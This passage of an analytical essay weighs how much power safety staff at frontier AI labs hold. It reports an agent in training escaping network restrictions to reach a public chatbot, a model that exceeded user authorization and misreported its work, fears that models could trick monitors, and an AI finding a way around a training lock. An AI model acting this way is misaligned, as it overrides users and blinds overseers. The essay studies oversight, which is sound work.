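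The August changes also gave staff some power over daily work. If OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said researchers could not proceed until their work met the new requirements, however long that took.

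OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. It had promised Superalignment a similar percentage, but that team had to ask for chips that other teams also wanted. A research team that wants to train a powerful model with tools must now accept monitoring and the computing power it uses, so the safety team doesn't have to keep arguing for that power. Managers could still abolish the requirement.

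On September 20, an agent in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the alert was of the most serious kind, staff took about two hours longer than the August rule allows. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Staff could detect the problem and stop the run, but it isn't known who ordered the wider pause or whether anyone opposed it.

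### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. It had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. In internal tests, the model was less likely than its predecessor to give up on a hard task, but it sometimes went beyond what the user had authorized and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI announced the decision on September 28, the day before its developer conference, where a new model would have been useful publicity.

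This decision is the best recent evidence that safety staff matter at OpenAI. Their tests were the stated reason for dropping a valuable product, and no public scandal over the model had forced the decision. But none of the accounts suggests that Altman wanted to release the model anyway, and earlier that month he had joined Amodei in calling for slower AI development. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, since customers would dislike an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. The decision shows that safety staff can influence managers who are willing to listen, but not whether they can overrule those who disagree.

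OpenAI gave up only the public release, as Anthropic did when it held back its Mythos models. It plans to investigate the fault and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, calls for alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment as well. Stopping internal use would be a harder decision than delaying a product, because the company would lose the model's help with research while its rivals kept using their own models.

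### The July letter and the November warnings

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter asking for US government support, involved far more employees than any resignation, with more than 1,100 signatories. If they all worked for the four companies that Glass.ai had counted, they would be roughly a tenth of the workforce. However, they had no formal power and did not threaten to leave.

By August all the frontier companies had adopted the word "pacing", and Axios describes the companies themselves as joining forces to sign the letter. The letter may have made executives more comfortable with calling for restraint. But if employers supported it, it is weak evidence about whether employees can make them do something they oppose. The attack on Hugging Face in the same month also gave executives and politicians their own reasons to worry.

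Employees have had a clearer effect on a smaller matter, OpenAI's political activities. 80,000 Hours reports that current staff raised concerns about these activities, and that this prompted "meaningful clarifications and commitments". But 80,000 Hours was encouraging employees to use their influence, so it had a reason to emphasize their success. It is also easier for a company to make a commitment about politics than to halt a training run.

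The warnings in November were more serious. In a report Axios published on November 24, more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI said that both companies had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones, and that staff had not found reliable ways to control them. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Staff also debated whether the most powerful models should ever be released to the public. Some favored giving them only to selected businesses and researchers, while others thought even internal use was too risky, according to NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'*.

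Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* reports that several employees feared executives would put profit before safety and no longer understood how severe the risks were. This suggests that the employees' access to the models had not given them enough influence over the executives. But the employees were anonymous, and those who speak to a journalist may be more worried than their colleagues.

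Neither company promised to stop training. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". Six days later Amodei announced the delay in pretraining. These warnings can't have caused the delay, because Anthropic had already told investors about it in October. Employees may have argued for it privately before then.

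Politicians reacted quickly to the November report. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reported that Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and that Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year to act. If either company now slows down further, it will be hard to tell whether staff persuaded managers internally or scared them by alarming Congress. Both would count as influence, but only internal persuasion is likely to work within weeks.

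### Secrecy during a takeoff

All these events happened while companies needed hundreds of researchers and much of the staff could find out what was going on. A company in a takeoff might restrict information, as Rogero expects. One reader of *Ten people on the inside* had heard that companies already keep some information within separate teams. If information were restricted this way, safety staff couldn't audit a dangerous project themselves and would have to persuade someone on each team to do it for them.

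Another reader replied that safety staff could miss an important result even at a company that wanted them to see it, because information spreads poorly in any fast-moving organization with more than a thousand people unless managers work to spread it. Keeping up would become even harder if AI began producing a month's worth of results every few days.

Managers might also move the most advanced work to a small inner group. Building a frontier model now takes many people, so managers have to trust a large staff. If AI did most of the work, a few dozen people might be enough. The reader who raised this possibility thought managers might do it to prevent leaks or to seize power.

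Suppose the group had 30 members. If 3.4% of the company's staff worked on safety and managers chose the group at random, it would contain one safety researcher on average, with about a 35% chance of containing none. But managers wouldn't choose at random, and the chief executive might include several safety researchers or none, depending on how cautious he or she was.

Protests could make companies more likely to exclude people concerned about misalignment. The same reader worried that companies would decide such people always cause trouble and stop hiring them. Managers may have learned from both the 2023 board crisis and the anonymous warnings in November to keep secrets from them. A researcher who speaks out before a takeoff may therefore help outsiders prepare but reduce her own chance of being involved when it begins.

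Safety staff might also lose the evidence they need to persuade managers. One researcher who spoke to Axios warned that models smarter than people would be able to trick their monitors. Tests of GPT-6.1 Astra revealed its faults, and managers acted on them. If a later model hid the same faults, a safety researcher might have only a suspicion to offer against promising results.

### What a threat to leave is worth

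Employees' strongest weapon in 2023 was the threat to leave. Its value depends on how much of the work they do. Suppose half of a company's researchers threaten to resign unless it stops using a dangerous model. If the AI keeps working at its old rate and the remaining people do too, the company keeps this share of its research output:

remaining output = AI's share + people's share × fraction of people who stay

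When AI does 10% of the research, the company would keep 10% + 90% × ½ = 55% of its output. When AI does 90%, it would keep 90% + 10% × ½ = 95%. The table shows how much extra time the company would need for research that would otherwise take 42 days.

| | AI does 10% | AI does 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Output lost if half the researchers leave | 45% | 5% |
| Extra time needed, if AI can carry on without them | 34 days | 2 days |
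| Extra time needed, if AI has to wait for people | 42 days | 42 days |

A chief executive with a one-month lead might give in to researchers who threatened to leave if their departure would cause a 34-day delay, but would have little reason to fear a two-day delay. Once AI did 90% of the work, the company would lose only 9.5% of its output even if 95% of its researchers left, roughly the share of OpenAI's staff who threatened to leave in the 2023 letter.

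The bottom row assumes that people do steps the AI can't skip, such as checking its code or approving its experiments. If half of them left, those steps would take twice as long and the rest of the work would have to wait. So researchers keep their bargaining power as long as they are the bottleneck, however small their share of the work. Managers could remove that power by letting the AI approve its own experiments, which would be more tempting during a strike.

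In August 2026 Claude still did none of Anthropic's research without human involvement, so the company's researchers could badly damage it by leaving. 80,000 Hours tells employees of frontier developers that they have influence "that may disappear soon". This is a reason to use that influence before a takeoff, for instance to obtain a binding rule on when the company must stop.

Researchers who leave can also hurt a company by joining a rival, warning the public or giving evidence to a government, and automation doesn't make any of these less damaging. But it would take time for a rival to use what they know or for a government to check their evidence.

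Automation could also strengthen a cautious board. OpenAI's directors reinstated Sam Altman in 2023 because the company could not function without the employees who threatened to leave with him. If AI had done 90% of the work, the directors might have kept Altman out and let the staff go. As employees lose bargaining power, whoever has legal and technical control of the models gains it, whether that is a chief executive who ignores safety or directors who take it seriously.

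### Evidence that would show real power

The strongest evidence would be a written rule letting safety staff halt a training run, and a case in which they used it against the chief executive's wishes. Suppose the head of safety stops a run and the chief executive demands that it resume. Under the company's rules, only the board can overrule the head of safety, and it declines to. She has real power if the run stays stopped until she is satisfied and she still has her job a year later.

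The published version of OpenAI's framework does not give anyone in her position that power. A Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, and "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject" its advice. A board committee oversees these decisions. The August rule on serious alerts comes closer, because under it staff are expected to stop an activity within minutes. How much power this gives them depends on who can restart the activity and whether safety staff can refuse.

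OpenAI's written rule on AI that improves itself might also take effect too late. The 2025 framework requires a halt if a model can fully automate AI research. One sign of this is an AI research scientist better than any human. The other is that the company makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. A six-week takeoff would end before the second sign could appear, so staff would have to argue that the AI was already better than any human scientist, and managers could dispute that. A rule that took effect after two weeks of such progress would give safety staff more power, because they would only have to show how long the progress had lasted.

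Records of past disagreements would also help. If OpenAI published every recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group and what leaders did with it, outsiders could see how often leaders refused. A record with no refusals would be hard to interpret, because the group might be powerful or might ask only for what leaders already wanted. If leaders first opposed a costly recommendation and then accepted it, with no recent incident or government threat to explain the change, that would be much better evidence of the group's power.

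OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would give safety staff power if someone who did not answer to the run's managers could reject the documentation, but little if the managers could approve it themselves.

A company could also protect safety staff from losing their power to automation. It could guarantee them access to every project that uses more than a certain amount of computing power, including secret ones, and let an outside auditor check that they have it. It could set up its computers so that a large training run can't start or resume without an electronic key held by the safety team. A chief executive who replaced every researcher with AI would then still need the safety team's consent for those runs, unless the company's engineers,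 or the AI itself, found a way around the lock.

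## Whether anyone can predict which developer will lead

A safety team with the power to halt training runs can halt only its own company's. That power matters little if another company reaches the takeoff first. People who want safety researchers to work for the leader therefore need to know well in advance which company will lead.

### How often the lead has changed

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a useful public record of which developer is ahead. Epoch AI calculates it from more than 50 tests of language models. It runs some of the tests itself and takes other scores from developers and the tests' creators. The index puts all the models on one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

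GPT-4 held first place for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 more models took first place. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

In those 17 changes, OpenAI often replaced its own model rather than another company's. First place passed between companies only nine times, according to the dates in Epoch AI's list of record-setting models. OpenAI then retook first place in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra.

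| Took first place | Company | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|
| February 29, 2024 | Anthropic | 40 |
| April 9, 2024 | OpenAI | 72 |
| June 20, 2024 | Anthropic | 84 |
| September 12, 2024 | OpenAI | 200 |
| March 31, 2025 | Google DeepMind | 16 |
| April 16, 2025 | OpenAI | 216 |
| November 18, 2025 | Google DeepMind | 23 |
| December 11, 2025 | OpenAI | 180 |
| June 9, 2026 | Anthropic | 86 |

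The median company stayed first for 12 weeks. OpenAI held first place about 80% of the time between February 2024 and June 2026, so the lead was less random than the seven-week figure suggests.

Epoch AI found that American developers had built every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Someone choosing between governments can therefore predict the leader more reliably than someone choosing between American companies.

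The ranking of AI developers changed quickly in autumn 2026. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Google seventh among developers on its index of model intelligence, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and three others. By early November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then overtook it with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that the company's next model, Neon, scored 61 and came third, behind larger and slower models.

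Other tests rank the models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance. It describes Neon as an impressive improvement but still overrated.

### What public scores miss

The Epoch index can identify a group of leading companies, but it can't reliably show which is first when they are a month apart. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 extends about three points, or roughly 11 weeks of progress at the recent rate, on either side of its score. One edition of the data puts Fable 5 slightly behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and a later one puts it slightly ahead.

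Which developer leads also depends on the kind of work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 points overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167. Since much AI research is coding, the company with the best overall score may not be closest to a takeoff.

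Public rankings also leave out unreleased models, which is a more serious problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that outsiders could not independently test Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it publicly. Anthropic's public model, Fable 5, was also hard to measure because an older model answered about 8% of the tasks on the Artificial Analysis index, mostly science questions. Fable 5's score therefore combines both models' results.

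Counting unreleased models could change the record of which developer led. OpenAI is first on Epoch's list from December 2025 to June 2026, but Anthropic had Mythos-class models from February. Anthropic may therefore have been ahead for four of those six months, unless OpenAI had a better unreleased model of its own.

The companies themselves may not know who is ahead. A reader of *Ten people on the inside* doubted that a developer would give way to a more advanced rival, partly because it could not be sure the rival was far ahead. The reader suggested finding a way for a developer to prove its lead without revealing how to catch up, and having developers make enforceable promises to give way to a rival that proved a lead. Such proof would also help researchers who want to join the leader, but it would reach them late.

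### What might predict the leader better

The company that leads at the start of a takeoff will be the first whose AI does most of the company's research well. The best predictor is therefore probably the share of a company's research that AI already does, but outsiders can't compare companies on this. Anthropic's figure of 26% comes from its own records, and its rivals publish nothing as detailed.

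Public tests of AI's research ability give some evidence about which developer will lead. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports results on five tasks in which a model develops language models by itself. Fable 5.1 scored 35%, and the previous leader, Claude Opus 5, scored 32%. Both are Anthropic models, which slightly favors Anthropic, but the test has only five tasks and covers only models that Vals AI can use. High test scores also don't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch index.

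Computing power has not reliably predicted which developer leads so far. Epoch's rough estimates suggest that xAI used more than seven times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later. Grok 4 still scored lower, at about 147 to GPT-5's 150. But a company's total computing power could matter more in a takeoff than it does now, because it would determine how many AI systems the company could run as researchers and how many experiments they could do.

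Google can pay for chips and staff from its advertising business, but Anthropic was far smaller than Google when its model first topped the Epoch index in February 2024. Anthropic's valuation rose sharply only afterwards, so some of its funding was a result of its success.

A company with poor security can lose its lead through theft or a pause in training, but OpenAI recovered quickly from its pauses. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on GDPx in November. Government backing could matter more than any of these factors, because a government could choose the leader or merge several companies.

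### How simple forecasts would have done

Epoch's dates show how well two simple rules would have predicted which company would be first on the Epoch index six months later. A forecaster who named the current leader on the first of every month from March 2024 to March 2026 would have been right 14 times out of 25. One who always named OpenAI would have been right 19 times.

The second result looks better partly because of hindsight. OpenAI was a sensible choice in early 2024, after leading for nearly a year, but nobody could have known then that it would keep leading most of the time. Both rules would also have been wrong for July through September 2026, when Anthropic led.

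People can bet on which company will top a public ranking of AI models at the end of a given month. Even if the betting odds had a good record of predicting those rankings, they would be only a rough guide to which developer will lead at takeoff. The bets depend on released models and usually run for weeks or months, whereas a researcher choosing an employer may need to look years ahead.

### How a takeoff could widen a small lead

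A 30-day lead could represent far more progress during a takeoff than in ordinary times, because the leader's AI keeps speeding up its research.

Suppose two companies follow the same path, 30 days apart, and each company's research speed doubles every 14 days once its takeoff begins. After 42 days of takeoff, the leader is working at eight times its old speed and has made as much progress as it used to make in 141 days. The rival started its takeoff on day 30 and has made 16 days' worth of progress since then. Measured at the old speed, the gap has grown from 30 days to about 125. Even a lead of one week would grow to about 47 days.

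A rival with more chips might improve faster but still catch up too late. If its research speed doubled every 10 days and the leader's doubled every 14, and nothing else limited either company, the rival would overtake the leader around day 122. By then the leader would have been far ahead for months, and its managers might already have made the decisions that mattered.

Several things could keep the gap small. The leader's progress might slow as it ran out of chips for experiments or reached the limits of what better software could do, and the rival would catch up about 30 days later. A rival might also steal the leader's model or hire people who knew its methods. If the leader released its model, rivals could study it and use it in their own research. The leader might also wait, by choice or because the companies had agreed on limits.

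If the gap between the leading developer and its competitors grows quickly, researchers who guess wrong about which company will lead may have almost no effect on the outcome, even if they work at the second company. If the gap stays small, several companies could reach dangerous levels of capability within weeks of each other, and safety staff would matter at all of them.

### How to divide researchers when the leader is uncertain

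Suppose there are 100 safety researchers and three developers, which have a 50%, a 30% and a 20% chance of leading at takeoff. Only the team at the leader does any good. Its benefit grows with the square root of its size, so a team four times as large achieves twice as much, because later recruits partly repeat what their colleagues are already doing. If the companies have *a*, *b* and *c* researchers,

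expected benefit = 0.5 × √*a* + 0.3 × √*b* + 0.2 × √*c*

The units have no meaning except for comparing one plan with another.

At a company with *n* researchers and a chance *p* of leading, one more researcher adds about *p* / (2√*n*) to the total. If that figure is higher at one company than at another, moving someone from the second to the first increases the total. The best split therefore makes the figure equal everywhere, which happens when each company's number of researchers is proportional to *p*².

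The squares of the three chances are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and they add up to 0.38. Dividing each by 0.38 gives shares of about 66%, 24% and 10%.

| Plan | Favorite (50%) | Second (30%) | Third (20%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 at the favorite | 0.5 × √100 = 5.0 | 0 | 0 | **5.0** |
| Equal split | 0.5 × √33.3 = 2.9 | 0.3 × √33.3 = 1.7 | 0.2 × √33.3 = 1.2 | **5.8** |
| Split of 66, 24 and 10 | 0.5 × √66 = 4.1 | 0.3 × √24 = 1.5 | 0.2 × √10 = 0.6 | **6.2** |

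Sending all the researchers to the developer favored to lead is the worst of the three plans. It produces 10 units if that developer leads and nothing if it doesn't. The equal split produces 5.8 units whichever developer leads.

The answer changes if a team needs at least 60 people to achieve anything, perhaps because the work requires many specialists at once. With 100 people in total, only one company can have a large enough team. Sending all 100 to the favorite still yields 5.0. The split of 66, 24 and 10 yields only 4.1, because the two smaller teams achieve nothing, and the equal split yields nothing.

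Concentrating researchers at one company is better only if the minimum team size is very high. Even with a minimum of 50, two teams of 50 at the favorite and the second company would yield 0.8 × √50, or 5.7, compared with 5.0 for concentration. Shlegeris thinks even ten people could do valuable work, at least in installing safety measures that others have developed. A minimum of 60 is more plausible for a team that has to invent a new way of aligning a model during the takeoff. Karnofsky's view that people work better among colleagues who share their aims also supports concentration, though less strongly.

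Being confident about which developer will lead is also a reason to concentrate people there. If three developers had chances of 80%, 15% and 5%, the best split would send 96 of the 100 people to the favorite, and sending all of them would be almost as good. But the favorite's chance would have to be much higher than the records of the two simple rules suggest. One rule was right 56% of the time and the other 76%, and both were used to forecast only six months ahead.

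### What a wrong guess costs

So far, researchers at the wrong company contribute nothing in the model, but if their research is exportable, a wrong guess loses less of the benefit. Suppose each researcher at another company is worth half as much to the leader as one on its own staff. With all 100 researchers at the favorite, the benefit is still 10 if the favorite leads. If another company leads, it gets the equivalent of 50 researchers, and the benefit is √50, or about 7.1. The expected benefit of placing everyone at the favorite rises from 5.0 to 8.5, slightly more than the 8.2 from an equal split.

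But somebody at the leading company has to adapt and install the research. Moving ten of the 100 to each of the other two companies would reduce the expected benefit by only about 1%, a small loss in exchange for having someone there who can use the work. It would also suit a plan in which most people go wherever they do their best research, even at a company that seems unlikely to lead.

Researchers can also correct a wrong guess by changing employers. Andrea Vallone spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded a safety research team, before moving to Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. At Anthropic she reports to Jan Leike, who also came from OpenAI. Her recent work at OpenAI was on users' emotional dependence on chatbots rather than catastrophic risk, but the two moves show that senior people can take their experience to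 a competitor.

Moving to whichever company leads would be impractical. A researcher who did so would have changed employers nine times between February 2024 and June 2026. If each hiring process took 60 days, she would have spent about two thirds of that period waiting to start a job, and both of Google's periods in first place would have ended before she arrived. She could reasonably move once or twice, when a change in the lead seems likely to last.

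Even one move can be expensive, because developers often pay partly in shares that *vest*, meaning that employees receive them only after staying for a set time. Someone who leaves early gives up the unvested shares, as Coxon did. Some new employers can offer shares to make up for the loss, but universities and governments usually can't.

Contracts can further delay a move between developers. California generally doesn't enforce agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor, but British courts may enforce them if they are reasonable, and Google DeepMind is based in London. Confidentiality terms apply in both places, so a researcher can take her skills but not her former employer's code or secret results. A company might also distrust someone who left its main rival during a takeoff.

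These difficulties matter most if researchers wait until takeoff to see which developer is ahead, because the takeoff may be over before that developer can hire them. A researcher has to move earlier, when there is weaker evidence about who will lead, or do research that the leader can use without hiring her.

### If the leader is the least careful company

Careful companies lose time to tests and delays that careless ones skip, so the leader at takeoff may well be less careful than most of its rivals. People who want to be at the leading company may then have to work for managers they don't trust.

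An extra researcher could matter more at a careless company, because she would have fewer colleagues doing the same work. Suppose a careful company has 100 safety researchers, a careless one has ten, and both are equally likely to lead. Under the same square-root rule, one more researcher adds about 0.05 units at the careful company or 0.16 at the careless one, if her company leads. Managers at the careless company could waste two thirds of her effort and she would still do slightly more good there. She might also have more harm to prevent there, which the calculation leaves out.

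Managers might waste more than that, as OpenAI's managers apparently did with the Superalignment team. One reader of *Ten people on the inside* expected a very irresponsible developer to stop staff from publishing evidence of danger, or from gathering it at all. The reader thought such a company might also distrust outside evidence, and was unsure which problem was worse.

Staff may not stay long enough to have an effect, either. Shlegeris has talked to many people who left leading companies because they thought the companies weren't cautious enough. Most found working there very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. A careless company could therefore hire ten safety researchers and have only three left when takeoff begins.

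Someone who joins anyway could start with work that the company wants for its own reasons. Another reader suggested safety measures that also improve the product, such as catching jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). Managers would have less reason to obstruct that work, though it might do little about a model that was hiding its own goals. If she expected obstruction to waste four fifths of her effort, she would do more good at the careful company, preferably on research that the careless one could adopt.

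## Whether safety hires speed up AI development or make it look responsible

A safety researcher who chooses a careful company may meet less obstruction, but she may also help that company reach a takeoff sooner. She could do so in four ways:

- She develops a method that makes models safer and also more useful.
- She helps other teams with their experiments, code or products.
- Her presence makes it easier for the company to recruit capabilities researchers.
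- Her presence convinces lawmakers that the company needs less regulation.

A safety researcher speeds up the developer's research when she creates new methods or helps colleagues. She could also affect recruitment and regulation by making the developer look responsible, even if her own research never improved a product.

### The dispute over human feedback

Rogero's example of safety research with commercial value is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people choose which of a model's answers they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. A developer can use this to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but also to make a chatbot more helpful and pleasant to use.

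Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017, when Dario Amodei was his manager. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended that work about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He had seen RLHF as a first step towards supervising models whose work people can't easily judge. He thought researchers would learn more from building a simple version and studying its failures than from predicting them. Once his team had a version that seemed ready for commercial use, some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products. Safety staff therefore helped product teams directly, as well as inventing a method those teams could use.

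Christiano denied that safety researchers' work on training models with human feedback had sped up AI much. He thought companies could get nearly the same results by training models to imitate good answers, and that someone else would have developed human feedback anyway. There were few safety researchers, and most weren't trying to make models more capable. He compared avoiding human feedback to opposing improvements to the tax code so that people would hate taxes more.

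Christiano later estimated that his work on human feedback and early language models from 2017 to 2020 might have sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He called this a wild guess.

Christiano's main critic in the comments, whom he calls Oliver, thought the damage was much greater. Oliver argued that human feedback was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He put its effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought they would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

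In the discussion below Christiano's post, Christiano guessed that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Oliver guessed eight to sixteen weeks, and also worried that having more companies in the race would make regulation harder. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to human feedback, so by his estimate that method alone brought AGI closer by at least four to eight weeks.

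Neither Christiano nor Oliver had conclusive evidence. Christiano had seen only modest differences between an OpenAI model trained with human feedback and an earlier one trained on examples that people had rated highly. Oliver pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he thought behaved too badly to be commercially viable, apparently because Microsoft had not used human feedback. But this account of Bing's training was a guess, and another reader thought Microsoft had used human feedback but done so poorly.

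Christiano conceded that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop training from human feedback, because the more advanced safety methods that build on it needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected. He also thought critics had a better case against safety-minded people who helped to train language models in the first place.

Their estimates date from early 2023, and improvements made after pretraining may matter more now. Koehler wrote in 2024 that work on such improvements was generally less likely than training larger models to bring dangerous AI closer. But Kaplan's figures for three Claude models suggest that later training can add a lot of capability. A safety researcher who improves this later training may therefore speed up AI development more than Koehler's advice implies.

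Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, objects more broadly to alignment research. He thinks the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give whoever uses it, including the power to create dangerous technologies, and that much alignment work speeds progress towards superintelligence. If he is right, even a method that makes a model perfectly obedient could increase the danger. But this objection also applies to university researchers if companies adopt their methods.

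### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

Research that mainly makes models more capable can also be called safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this problem affects benchmarks, the standard tests for measuring progress. Safetywashing is their term for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

They first collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics, reasoning and medical knowledge. They put every benchmark on the same scale and combined the results into one capability score:

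capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

Each *z* is a model's standardized score on one benchmark. The weights *w* come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that varies most between models. The resulting single score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation with capability measures little that they don't.

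| Intended subject | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Recognizing moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Supervising AI that knows more than people | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
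| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability and to the computing power used in training, so a company could raise them just by training a larger model. More capable models did worse on the tests of flattery and weapons knowledge, so a safety researcher who works on those problems is measuring something other than general progress.

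A high correlation doesn't prove that every method for raising a score makes models more capable. In the study, the Brier score, which penalizes a model for confident wrong answers, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, but it can still fairly compare two methods on the same model. The study also left out areas without well-established benchmarks, such as understanding what happens inside models. It measured tests rather than people's work, so it can't show how much of a safety researcher's effort helps capabilities.

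Ren and colleagues recommend working on problems that will persist or get worse as models improve. That is sensible advice for anyone joining a developer, because capabilities researchers will probably solve the other problems anyway.

### A rough estimate of the speedup

Imagine a company with 2,000 staff, of whom 100 are safety researchers and 1,900 work on capabilities. If 20% of the safety researchers' effort also helps capabilities, they add

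100 × 20% = 20 people's work, and 20 ÷ 1,900 ≈ 1.05%

A result that would take the others 730 days arrives after about 722, roughly a week earlier.

This calculation assumes that all the other staff work on capabilities, that spillover effort is as productive as theirs, and that progress is proportional to effort. It also assumes that the company would not otherwise have spent the 100 salaries on anything that sped up its research. The table changes one assumption at a time.

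| Changed assumption | Arrival of the two-year result |
|---|---|
| None | 8 days earlier |
| 50% of safety effort helps capabilities | 19 days earlier |
| Only 500 of the other staff work on capabilities | 28 days earlier |
| Progress grows with the square root of effort | 4 days earlier |
| The company would otherwise have hired 100 capabilities researchers | 29 days later |

If safety researchers take posts that capabilities researchers would have filled, they slow the company down. This is most likely when the company has a fixed budget or number of desks. A company that can easily raise more money would probably hire both.

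A rare invention could change the estimate most. The estimate assumes that safety work speeds up AI development in small, steady amounts, but on Oliver's figures human feedback alone saved the industry at least four weeks. If the 100 researchers had a 10% chance of inventing something that saved 12 weeks, the expected speedup would double to about 16 days. Other companies that copied the invention would speed up too.

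Some safety work slows research down. If monitoring all the company's research took 20% more computing power, as OpenAI estimates for its own monitoring, and chips were the only limit, a result that would have taken 730 days would take 146 days longer. A safety team that persuaded managers to accept this delay would slow research many times more than its spillover sped it up.

### What a week is worth

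If takeoff begins a week earlier, everyone preparing for it loses a week. The 2025 count found about 1,100 people working full-time in AI safety, so that is roughly 21 person-years of work. The company's 100 safety researchers spend the other 80% of their time on safety, which comes to 160 person-years over two years. If their work was as useful as other people's, they would add over seven times as much safety work as was lost to the speedup.

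The gain from safety hires would disappear if they brought takeoff forward by about seven and a half weeks. Oliver's estimate of the speedup from human feedback reaches that range, so whether a safety team like this one helps at all could depend on whether he or Christiano is right.

The lost week may also be worth more than an average one. Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers can study models that are close to being dangerous, and an earlier takeoff removes a week from that period. If that week were worth three ordinary ones, a speedup of two and a half weeks would cancel the benefit.

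A fast takeoff makes timing matter more in some ways. If it began while a regulator was still waiting for a reporting law to take effect, there would be no time to catch up. But if the law were equally likely to take effect at any point in the two years, the chance that the lost week made the difference would be only about 1%. It also matters which company speeds up. In the earlier example of two companies whose research keeps accelerating, a one-week lead grew to the equivalent of 47 days. A small speedup at one company could therefore give it a large advantage over its rival, which would be good only if that company were the more careful of the two.

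Once takeoff has begun, help from people matters less. A 1% speedup shortens a six-week takeoff by about ten hours. If AI does 90% of the research and spillover from safety work speeds up only the human part by 1%, it saves about one hour. But alignment researchers will be trying to make the AIs that do research follow instructions more reliably, and a method that did this could speed up nearly all the work.

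Developing AI faster now might make the takeoff slower. Koehler describes a possible *hardware overhang*, in which chips accumulate while software progress is slow. A company that later found the missing software could run it on all those chips at once, leaving the world less time to adapt. This is a reason to doubt that every delay helps, but a difference of a week would hardly change the number of chips.

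### What experts told 80,000 Hours

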